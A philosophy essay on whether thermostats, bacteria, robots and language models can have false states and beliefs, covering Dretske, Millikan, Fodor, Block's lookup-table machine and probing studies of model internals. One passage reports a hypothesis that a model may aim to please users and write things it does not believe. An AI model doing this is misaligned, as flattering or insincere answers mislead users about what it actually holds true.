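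A device is broken if it can't do what it is for. A state misrepresents, or is false, if it represents things as they are not. A system is misled if it works normally but misleading evidence puts it into a false state. A believer is mistaken if she believes something false, so only a believer can be mistaken. Even a thermostat can be broken without being in a false state, and vice versa.

| Thermostat | Broken? | In a false state? | Misled? |
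|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed on "too cold" in a cold room | Yes | No | No |
| Jammed on "too cold" in a warm room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working, but in a cold draught in a warm room | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is based on the assumption that the thermostat has states about the room that can be true or false. Some people would go further and say that it has beliefs.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

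In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, and off when it is a degree warmer. He credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He does not credit it with beliefs about its own beliefs, or about who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy says that the thermostat does no reasoning, but he doesn't think this prevents it from having beliefs.

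McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. But doing so can help with repairs. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, the upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have wrongly believed the water was too cold. Neither was wrong. A controller had signalled for the hot water to stop, but a valve had stuck.

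A fault can also produce a false state. McCarthy describes a shared computer that won't run one user's program. An error in the code may have caused it to record falsely that he has used up his share of its time. Someone who thinks of this as a false belief can look for the record, and then for what made it false.

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and being told the three beliefs. Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage, but he calls the claim his favourite example of exaggeration about computers.

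Searle's best-known argument against such claims is the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells her which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. Her answers may convince Chinese speakers that she knows the language, but she doesn't understand a word of it, and Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding. McCarthy could accept this and still say that his thermostat has beliefs. He says we needn't suppose it understands the concept of being too cold, because the sentence "The room is too cold" has its structure in our language, not in the thermostat's. The two still disagree about whether something can have a belief without understanding anything.

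Another worry is that the thermostat's state may be about the room only because of us. Dretske's example of a doorbell, which Feser (2010) explains, illustrates this. Suppose a faulty doorbell rings when nobody has pressed the button. In the sense in which smoke means fire, the ringing means only that current is flowing in the circuit, which is true. Nothing can mean something false in that sense, because smoke doesn't mean fire unless there is a fire. We can say that the bell wrongly signalled a visitor only because we use doorbells to find out when someone is at the door.

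The thermostat seems to be in the same position, since people make thermostats to control room temperature. For something to be in a false state independently of what people want from it, it needs a purpose that nobody gave it.

### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske looked for such a purpose in marine bacteria whose internal magnets steer them away from oxygen. The magnets work like a compass needle. They passively align even a dead cell with the Earth's field, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation*. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes down towards the north, so a cell that swims north also swims down.

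The cells are easy to mislead with a magnet. Strange Horizons describes how Richard Blakemore, who reported on such bacteria in 1975, brought a magnet close to his microscope and saw the swimming cells swerve together. A bar magnet in the right place would lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them.

Nothing in these cells is broken, since their magnets line up with the field as they always do. Whether the cells are in a false state depends on what the state means. If a ship carried some northern bacteria to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upwards as it runs north, they would again swim up and die, though this time they really would be heading north.

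| If the state means | Near a bar magnet | In the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| "The magnetic field runs this way" | True | True |
| "North is this way, or there is a magnet nearby" | True | True |
| "North is this way" | False | True |
| "There is less oxygen this way" | False | False |

All four descriptions fit as long as the bacteria stay in their usual waters with no magnets nearby, so we can't choose between them just by looking at what normally happens. If we choose one of the first two, the cells were never wrong, and they died only because north, or the magnet, happened to lie in a dangerous direction.

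This is an instance of what Fodor called the disjunction problem. It arises for what he called the crude causal theory, which Robert Cummins discusses in *Covariance II*. According to this theory, a type of mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose that cats reliably cause a certain symbol in someone's mind, and that small dogs on dark nights do too.

1. A symbol means whatever reliably causes it.
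2. What reliably causes this symbol is something's being either a cat or a small dog on a dark night.
3. So the symbol means "cat or small dog on a dark night".
4. So when a small dog causes it on a dark night, it is true.

On this theory, anything that would reliably trigger a person's symbol is part of what the symbol means. If a dog would reliably trigger the symbol we wanted to say means "cat", then the symbol also applies to the dog, and she isn't wrong about it.

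We could exclude dark nights by counting only what causes the symbol in good conditions, but we need to know what the symbol means to know which conditions are good. Darkness makes it harder to recognise cats, but it doesn't interfere with a symbol that means "cat or small dog on a dark night". Similarly, a bar magnet interferes with a state that means "north is this way", but not with one that means "north is this way, or there is a magnet nearby".

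### What the state is for

Dretske and Ruth Millikan both appeal to functions to solve the problem. A thing can have a function without performing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man whose pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even though it no longer can. On the usual account, it has this function because natural selection favoured such glands for secreting melatonin. Unlike the doorbell's function, the gland's didn't require anyone to intend it. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating cats and still occur when there isn't one. If you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street as a cat, your state is false because it is about the paper but has the content "cat".

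Dretske's account of belief relies on functions that come from learning. As Stich explains, conditioning causes a state that already indicates something to produce a movement, because of what the state indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that thing, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a proto-belief. Suppose a pigeon gets grain if it pecks a key while a red light is on. Training connects a brain state that the red light produces to pecking. If an orange light later produces the same state, the pigeon pecks but gets no grain, and its state has misrepresented the light as red.

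The training period matters because of how Dretske defines information. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a state carries the information that the light is red only if, given the state and some background conditions, the light is certain to be red. So information can't be false. But a state gets its content from the information it carries at the end of the training period, and the state can be false if it later occurs without carrying that information.

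But an orange light would have produced the same state during training if the experimenter had shown one. Why did the state acquire the function of indicating red, rather than red or orange? This is the disjunction problem again. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that learning doesn't give Dretske the possibility of misrepresentation he needs. Dretske could answer that the pigeon got its grain when the light was red, and never when it was orange. That seems a good answer, but it concerns when pecking is rewarded rather than what produces the state.

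Millikan makes this the centre of her theory. She says that the content of a signal depends on its consumer, which is her term for whoever or whatever responds to it. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Running into a tree is a good way to survive a leopard, so the first call means that there is a leopard. It would mean this even if the monkeys often gave the call by mistake.

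In the bacterium, the consumer is whatever makes the cell swim in the direction its magnets point. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, points out that magnetic north turns the magnets and oxygen doesn't, but that knowing where north is would not help the cell. The magnets help it by moving it out of oxygen-rich water. So on Millikan's view, the state means that there is less oxygen this way, and it is false both near the bar magnet and in the southern hemisphere.

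PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes the main objection to such theories, which is that functions aren't definite enough to determine what a state means. The magnets helped earlier bacteria in several ways at once: they lined up with the field, took the bacteria down, took them away from oxygen and kept them alive. Millikan can say that going down was useful because it avoided oxygen. But avoiding oxygen was useful because it kept the bacteria alive, so by the same reasoning the state might mean only "it is safer this way".

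Biologists may also be wrong about what the magnets are for. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports on a bacterium from New England that swims south, while other magnetic bacteria in the northern hemisphere swim north. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* says the discovery called into question the usual theory that the magnets help the cells stay in a middle zone with the right amount of oxygen. This is compatible with Millikan's view, since we might discover what a state means just as we discover what a gland does. But it shows that nobody can tell what the state means from the cell's present behaviour.

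A more serious problem is that functions of this kind depend on the past. Dretske imagined a whirlwind that happened to assemble an exact copy of his car. The needle on its fuel gauge would move as the tank emptied, but he held that it wouldn't represent the fuel level, because it would have no such function. By the same reasoning, an exact copy of Ines that came together by chance this morning would have no beliefs about milk, even if she went on to plan pancakes. This is hard to accept for the same reason as the claim that Numan and her sister, with identical brains, could differ in whether they believed there was juice.

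### Which cause depends on which

Fodor's own solution doesn't appeal to the past. He says dogs cause the cat symbol only because cats do. If cats stopped causing it, dogs would stop too, since people apply it to dogs only when they mistake them for cats. But if dogs stopped causing it, say because people's eyesight improved, cats would go on causing it. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and he says the symbol means the thing whose connection to it doesn't depend on the other connections.

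This gives an unexpected result for the bacteria. The Earth's field and the bar magnet both turn the cell by acting on the magnets inside it. If the cell lost those magnets, neither would turn it. The dependence between the two connections therefore runs both ways, so the state seems to mean at most that the magnetic field runs this way. In that case, the state isn't false when the bar magnet leads the cell to its death. This need not trouble Fodor, because it is hardly obvious that bacteria can be wrong about anything.

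The theory has more trouble with the cats, because it has to explain why the dogs' connection to the symbol depends on the cats'. Fodor can't use the natural explanation, that the symbol means "cat" and people apply it to dogs only by mistake, because he is trying to say what makes the symbol mean "cat". L'Hôte (2009) thinks that function-based theories explain error better than Fodor's does, and considers this their main advantage.

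Both approaches have difficulty with errors that everyone always makes. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that there might turn out to be no colours. Our experience of a tomato as red would then be false in the same way every time. But Dretske, Millikan and Fodor all explain what a state means by what it tracks. If our experiences of red track some way that surfaces reflect light, these theories suggest that the experiences represent that way of reflecting light, and so are true. A defender of these theories might be happy to conclude that red is a way of reflecting light, but Mendelovici's point is that a theory of meaning shouldn't rule out in advance that nothing is red.

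Philosophers still disagree about how far these theories succeeded. The blog discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* opens with three philosophers who think nobody has solved the disjunction problem, and an author who thinks the theories made important progress.

None of these theories requires a state to take part in reasoning before it can be false, so if one of them is right, misrepresentation doesn't require reasoning. If they all fail, that alone is no reason to think reasoning is needed, since they were also supposed to explain human thoughts and would have failed there too. Someone could still argue that reasoning settles what a state means. On this view, Ines's belief is about milk, rather than white liquid in cartons, partly because she concludes from it that she can make pancakes. This might explain what Ines's belief means, but it would leave the bacterium's state with no definite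 meaning, and we couldn't say that the magnet had made it false.

### The caterpillar and the lamp

A system can be in a false state and have no way to correct it. Some caterpillars find food by climbing trees towards the light. When more light enters one eye than the other, the legs on that side move more slowly, which turns the caterpillar towards the light. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve.

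A caterpillar blind in one eye goes round in circles, and it is reasonable to say that its steering is broken. The starving caterpillar's steering works perfectly, but if the difference in light between its eyes serves to show the way to the leaves, then the caterpillar is in a false state and the lamp has misled it.

A caterpillar drawn to a lamp at the foot of a tree can't find out that the light has led it away from food. There are no leaves there, and it gets hungrier, but neither fact affects where it goes, because only light steers it. If someone moved the lamp to the top of the tree, the caterpillar would climb up again, but in response to the lamp, not to its failure to find food. If people kept lamps under trees for long enough, natural selection might correct the species by producing caterpillars that ignored them, but it wouldn't correct this caterpillar.

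Flores concludes that caterpillars like this have no belief about which way is up. If Sheryl believes that the market is on Fridays, the fact that the caterpillars' error can't be corrected isn't enough to show that they lack a belief. But Sheryl plans her week around the market and tells people when it is. The caterpillar's state only turns it left or right, so there is much less reason to call it a belief.

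### A robot in the wrong corridor

A robot can recover from an error like this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a hospital robot is taking lunch to Ward 4, which is down either the east or the west corridor. The robot starts by treating the two as equally likely. Its sensor reads signs and outputs "east" or "west", and it is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever corridor the ward is in.

The chance of the reading "east" is 0.9 if the ward is to the east and 0.1 if it is to the west. That reading is therefore nine times as likely if the ward is to the east, so by Bayes' theorem the robot should multiply its odds on east by nine when the reading is "east" and divide them by nine when it is "west". To turn odds of 9 to 1 into a probability, it divides 9 by 9 + 1, which gives 0.9.

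The ward is to the west, but a painter has put the sign at the junction back the wrong way round. The robot reads this sign twice, gets "east" both times and sets off down the east corridor. On the way it passes three correct signs and reads "west" on each.

| Reading | Odds on east | Probability of east |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| East (swapped sign) | 9 to 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
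| East (swapped sign again) | 81 to 1 | 81/82 ≈ 0.988 |
| West | 9 to 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| West | 1 to 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| West | 1 to 9 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

After the third correct sign, the robot assigns the west corridor a probability of 0.9, so it turns round. It has only multiplied and divided one number, without explicit reasoning in the sense of entertaining or writing out sentences.

Nothing broke, and the sensor read the swapped sign accurately, but the sign misled the robot as it would have misled a person. The robot's probability of 0.988 still allowed a small chance that the ward was to the west, so it wasn't strictly false. But it was far from the truth, and it sent the robot down the wrong corridor just as a false belief would have. A language model can be misled in a comparable way when its developers train it on false statements, as discussed below.

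The robot was also more confident than it should have been. It treated its two readings as independent, but both came from the same sign, so the second added almost no evidence. If it had counted them as one, its probability for east would have risen only to 0.9, and the three correct signs would have lowered it to 1/82, or about 0.012. Better signs wouldn't have removed this error, because it came from the program's assumptions. If the robot had stayed at the junction and kept reading the swapped sign, it would have become more and more sure of the wrong corridor. It recovered because it came across better evidence and its state could change in response, unlike the caterpillar's.

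### What would make it reasoning, or belief

Whether the robot reasons depends on the standard, as it did with the parrot Griffin. By Kornblith's standard, it reasons if its states represent corridors and signs and interact because of what they represent. Boghossian would also require the robot to take the readings to support its conclusion, and multiplying by nine doesn't show that it does.

Broome would ask whether the robot is open to correcting the step it takes, and not just the resulting number. As described, it isn't. If a programmer had typed "divide" instead of "multiply", the robot's confidence in the wrong corridor would have risen with every correct sign, and it would not have detected the error. A robot that recorded where it found each ward, and changed its method when its forecasts were poor, would come closer to reasoning in Broome's sense.

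Another test is whether the robot can take back a step. Suppose it has read only the swapped sign, and a nurse messages it that the painter put that sign up the wrong way round. It ought to stop counting those readings in favour of east. But if it has stored only the number 0.988, it has no record of how it reached that number and can't remove the readings. The chimpanzees did better when they learned that an earlier clue was misleading.

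Whether the robot believes anything is also disputed. It seems to meet Flores's requirement, which doesn't demand reflection or awareness. She suggests that, on a Bayesian view of rationality, believers update this way when nothing interferes with their response to evidence. But she presents the requirement only as necessary for belief, so meeting it isn't enough to make the robot a believer.

Those who think belief needs no reasoning could add that the state must combine with the robot's goals to guide its actions. The robot's state does this if getting lunch to Ward 4 counts as a goal. Dretske's conditions for belief are stricter, and a robot with one number and a ready-made program doesn't meet them.

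Defenders of the premise requirement would ask what else the robot can do with its state, such as whether it could work out that lunch will be late if it also stored the fact that the west corridor is closed at noon. Even if it could, it only treats its claim about the ward as more or less likely, so on Ross and Schroeder's account it might have a high degree of confidence but no belief. MacFarlane similarly allowed dogs degrees of confidence but denied them beliefs. Davidson would require the robot to understand that it could be wrong, and turning round in a corridor doesn't show that it understands this.

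An engineer could try to supply several of these things by giving the robot a map, a timetable and a record of its past readings, but none of them would remove the worry about the doorbell. The number 0.988 is about a corridor because programmers set it up that way, and someone who thinks this is the trouble with McCarthy's thermostat will say the same about a much cleverer robot. On Dretske's view, it would help if the robot's states acquired their functions through its own learning. Searle would still say that no program, however it came about, is enough for understanding.

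## On what grounds machines are credited with beliefs

When a hospital robot turns round in a corridor, we naturally say that it now thinks Ward 4 is to the west. Dennett thinks we may take such talk at face value if it helps us predict what the robot will do. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. To take it towards a chess computer, we assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will choose a sensible move. We can then predict, without knowing anything about its program, that it will move its queen out of danger. Dennett contrasts this with predicting what a thing will do from its design, as we do with an alarm clock, or from the laws of physics. He holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, and that there is nothing more to having them.

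In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block challenged views of this kind by describing a machine that would talk just like a thinking person, although nothing inside it would resemble thinking.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions about them, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything someone might type. He wrote "capacity" rather than "disposition"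 because an intelligent person might be paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

His machine has this capacity. Suppose its programmers want it to talk for an hour in the character of Block's Aunt Bertha.

1. They list every sentence the judge could type first.
2. For each of these, they write one sensible reply that Aunt Bertha might give.
3. Under each reply, they list every sentence the judge could type next, write a reply to each of those, and carry on until the hour is full.

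This gives the programmers a branching tree of conversations. If the judge types "Is there any milk in the fridge?", the machine finds the branch that starts with that sentence and prints the reply below it, perhaps "Yes, a full carton." If the judge then types "So could you make pancakes tonight?", the machine goes one step further down the branch and prints "I could if I had eggs." The machine hasn't worked anything out, and Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

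The tree is finite, because a person can type only so many sentences in an hour, but nobody could build it. Suppose the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, far fewer than English allows. The number of possible sequences would reach a million after two turns and 10<sup>81</sup> after 27. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so at one exchange a minute, the programmers would need more entries than there are atoms to cover the first 27 minutes.

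Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity would be intelligent, however unrealistic it was. But no real machine can hold a tree that large, so one that keeps up a sensible conversation on any subject must be doing something else, and its behaviour is some evidence of what goes on inside it.

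In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block answers the objection that every machine displays only the intelligence of the people who made it. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would display its own intelligence, whereas each pun the table machine makes is one that a particular programmer thought of. He compares the table machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. One difference in behaviour is that the machine has nothing to say once the hour is over. But people don't talk for ever either, and a large enough tree would cover a lifetime, so it is hard to believe that this difference is why the machine is unintelligent.

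### What the table shows about belief

Block chose intelligence as his target because he thought attempts to define belief by behaviour had already failed. What people do because of one belief depends on what else they believe and want. Someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for the cone if she thinks it is full of axle grease. Dennett can accept this, since an interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together. Block's table is a harder problem for him, because the intentional stance would predict the machine's replies very well. The machine talks as if it believed there was milk, and apologises for its mistake if the judge types that Tom has drunk it.

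It seems wrong, though, to say that the machine believes there is milk. Its replies about milk, pancakes and shopping are separate entries, which agree only because the programmers made them agree. If someone changed the first reply to "No, we've run out", the entries further down would still mention a full carton. Ines, by contrast, has a single lasting state that helps explain what she says about the milk, what she plans for supper and what she does in the supermarket.

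The table machine lacks both reasoning and any state that carries the information about the milk from one reply to the next. Numan can't reason either, but she has such a state, and that is much of why it is tempting to say she believes there is milk. Block's example therefore gives us good reason to doubt that behaving like a believer is enough for belief. But it doesn't support the premise requirement, because the missing state would explain our verdict just as well as the missing reasoning.

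### Language models on the three accounts

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It turns every word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, in which each word's list picks up information from the words before it. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. To write a reply, a program chooses a probable next word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text by adjusting its permanent settings, called weights, until it gives higher probabilities to the words that came next in that text. They then train it further to give answers that people rate highly.

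Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which a small model learned to calculate its answers. This counts against the suspicion, at least for that model, that it only retrieves memorised answers as Block's table does. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two. At first it got the sums it had practised right and most others wrong, as one would expect from memorising. After much more training it got the others right too, and the researchers found that it was now adding by a general method that in effect placed the numbers round a circle.

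On an interpretationist account, how a system produces its behavior internally doesn't matter in itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a test from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Block's machine would pass this test.

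David Chalmers offers a way to use a behavioural test without settling what belief is. He says that a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. Block's machine would have quasi-beliefs, and language models very probably do too. An interpretationist and Block would disagree about whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The term is useful because much of what engineers want to know about a model, such as what it will do next, depends only on its quasi-beliefs.

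For a dispositionalist, a language model partly matches the usual pattern of belief. If Ines tells a chatbot that she has milk, it will say so when she asks, suggest pancakes, and leave milk off a shopping list. It is much less clear whether it would be surprised by an empty carton, since surprise in people involves feeling as well as a change in what they say. A dispositionalist may therefore have no yes-or-no answer to whether the chatbot believes that Ines has milk.

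### The board inside the model

Representationalists ask whether something inside the model represents the milk and plays the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. The inner states must carry information, affect what the system does, interact as they would in ordinary reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and result from some kind of selection.

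One example is a model trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues gave the model only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of a board, and it learned to continue the lists with moves that were nearly always legal. To find out how, they used a probe, a small separate program whose only input is the model's activations. It classified each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

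This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could compute the board. So the researchers changed the activations so that the probe's output for a disc switched from one colour to the other. The model then suggested moves that suited the altered board, which is hard to explain unless it had been using those activations to keep track of the discs.

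There is similar evidence that the structure of a model's states can match the structure of what they represent. After a few examples pairing names for reds with the numerical codes computers use for colours, GPT-3, which had processed only text, could match names and codes for blues. Training also selects for weights that reduce errors, roughly as evolution selects for traits that help an animal survive. Someone who thinks content depends on functions can therefore allow that a model's states have content.

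The condition about ordinary reasoning is the hardest to establish. Other researchers have suggested that the Othello model picks its moves with thousands of one-off rules rather than a few principles. If so, it would still represent the board, but it would be less like someone thinking about a game. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. They take the five conditions to establish representation, and treat belief as a further step.

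### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

A model can represent a board without taking anything to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for something closer to belief, an internal state that sorts claims into true and false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

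| Criterion | What the inner mark must do | Does it involve reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark claims correctly on subjects the model should know about | No |
| Coherence | Fit together logically, including for sentences with "not" and "and" and for rewordings | Not necessarily |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way on every subject | No |
| Use | Help to determine the output as a belief would | Sometimes |

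Accuracy is a surprising requirement, since people have false beliefs and a developer could fill a model's training text with lies. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that the model draw reasonable conclusions from its evidence, which would have made reasoning part of their first criterion. They chose accuracy because truth is easier to test for, and because true beliefs would help explain why models do their tasks so well. They apply the criterion only to questions the model ought to get right, and regard it as a starting point from which researchers can look for false beliefs.

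A probe can easily be accurate by accident. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but all their sentences were of the type "Paris is the capital of France", with no "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. So the probes weren't detecting truth, though they might have been detecting something that usually goes with it, such as whether people often write the sentence.

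Applying the second criterion, coherence, would have revealed this problem. Coherence doesn't require the model to reason, because a state could be coherent from the start, as beliefs would be if people stored them like maps. But a model would fail the criterion if it marked "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French" as true and could not judge whether the two joined by "and" were true.

The use criterion comes closest to the premise requirement, though a model or person can meet it in two ways. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, then altered the activations that seemed to mark truth. A model passes this kind of test if its answers change. Numan would pass too, since she says there is milk because she remembers that there is. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, in which researchers tell the model that it is raining and offer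 it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to keep dry. They then reverse the truth mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was combining that claim with the aim of staying dry, which on the loose definition is a small piece of reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein note that no thorough tests of this kind existed yet.

### Whether models act on what they represent

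Beliefs also have to guide action in a fairly stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that models meet this requirement. They aren't much worried that models mostly produce text. A person who lived entirely through typed messages could still have beliefs, and some models now control robot arms or write and test software. A coding agent, a model with access to files and other tools, often writes a plan, carries it out over many steps and changes it when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes there is a bug in a certain file and wants to fix it.

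They see three complications. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions. In the systems they describe, each session starts afresh, so beliefs don't build up across sessions. And training may give a model a mix of tendencies rather than one set of aims. The first complication seems the least serious, since a cook who makes what the customer ordered still has beliefs about the kitchen.

The objection Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is that small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. If a model treats a claim as true under one wording and as false under another, it is unclear which it believes. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have one stable aim across conversations, such as pleasing the user, and often write things it does not believe. The second reply needs independent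 support for the same reason that claims about masking do. Without it, one could explain away any inconsistency by saying that the model was lying. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open.

Starting each conversation afresh also affects whether a model meets the revision requirement. Suppose a model's training text said that the farmers' market was on Fridays. If Ines types that it has moved to Sundays, the model will say "Sunday" for the rest of the conversation, but it will tell the next user "Friday" because its weights haven't changed. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that by Helton's standard, the temporary states in a conversation could be beliefs while the stored ones in the weights could not. But the stored state would be rather like Sheryl's view of the market, and if her view is a belief despite being stuck, then being stuck doesn't rule out the model's stored state being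 one too.

### Predicting words, touching nothing, meaning nothing

Many sceptics say that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they reproduce likely patterns of words without understanding them.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this objection confuses what developers train a system to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but keeping track of the truth helped. Similarly, someone guessing the next word in a physics textbook will do better if they know some physics. The Othello model is a small example, because it keeps track of a board to predict moves. Their reply shows that predicting words doesn't rule out belief, but whether any model has beliefs depends on evidence about what training has produced.

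Another objection is that a model trained on text has never had contact with what the text is about. Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can take the place of one of them in small talk. Then the other islander invents a catapult and writes about it. The octopus has never seen anything on land, and Bender and Koller think it would have no idea what the message was about.

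Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they doubt that representing something requires direct contact with it. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. A barometer can indicate a storm it hasn't touched, because falling air pressure affects both. An octopus this clever might also form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many current models also process pictures, so even if this objection succeeds, it doesn't apply to all of them.

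Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye object that language models lack intentions. One reason this might matter is that speakers usually mean something by their words because they intend to communicate it. If nothing in a chatbot intends to tell Ines anything, its sentence "You have milk" may be no more an assertion than the same words formed by chance in sand.

Whether a system's sentences mean anything is a different question from whether it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who knows no French could read a French sentence aloud without meaning anything by it, and would still have plenty of beliefs. Conversely, some philosophers think a model's words could refer to things because the model is part of our linguistic community, whatever its psychology. So if a model had no communicative intentions, its sentences would be weaker evidence of belief, because we couldn't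 treat them as sincere statements of what it believes. If it had no intentions of any kind, the case for its having beliefs would suffer more. Dennett and Stalnaker explain belief partly by what someone does to get what she wants, and on such accounts a thing that never set out to do anything could hardly have beliefs. The behaviour of coding agents is some evidence that models do set out to do things.

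### The limits of looking inside

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that examining activations alone could show whether a model has beliefs, though they don't deny that models have them.

One difficulty is that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In the Othello model, probes give very different results depending on whether they look for "black" and "white" or for "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might also have found "widely believed by experts", which applies to nearly all the same sentences. Even promising results can be hard to interpret. Some researchers now think models mark truth along two directions in their activations, one of which depends on whether a sentence contains a negation. It isn't obvious what in a human mind would correspond to that.

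Their main worry is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose Ines doubts that it will rain on Saturday but plans her party as if it will, because a wet party would be a disaster. She accepts that it will rain without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with the rest of her plans, so a similar state in a model might do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. A belief should change with the evidence but not when only the stakes change, so we can tell the two apart by changing the stakes alone. If the party moved indoors, Ines would stop planning for rain, even though her evidence about the weather was the same.

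A similar problem arises if beliefs vary with the task, as Marley-Payne thinks Ben's beliefs about the bridge do. An observer would have to watch Ben both talking and driving to discover that his beliefs vary. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying how models behave across many conversations, varying the wording, the earlier messages and the tools available. They compare studying activations alone to studying an ostrich feather in the hope of discovering flight.

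The meaning of an inner state depends on what it does in different situations. But behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine has beliefs, because Block's machine, which looks up its responses in a table, could behave correctly in all of them. Ruling out both a lookup table and an acceptance takes evidence about inner states as well as behaviour.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder carried out a large behavioural study of this sort in 2026. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should explain its answers to many different questions about it. They tested nine models in three settings, with 500 cases in each:

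- Given a patient's age, blood pressure history and similar details, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Given what one player knows partway through a game of Werewolf, in which most players are trying to expose secret "werewolves" among them, is a certain other player a werewolf?
- Given the materials of a social science experiment, will the average result be higher in condition A than in condition B?

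For each case, the model was asked sixteen separate questions. Three asked for a likelihood, one of them as an exact probability. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these just asked whether to act, for example by screening the patient or voting the player out. Four told the model to say yes if the probability was above a certain level, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

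The bets show how the questions are related. Each bet pays *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. With a probability *p* of disease, the average gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). A model that assigns a 15 per cent chance of disease and aims only to maximise its average points should therefore take the bet when *r* is greater than about 5.7 and decline it when *r* is lower.

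| Points for a win | Probability needed | Choice at 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | Decline |
| 9 | 10% | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | Accept |

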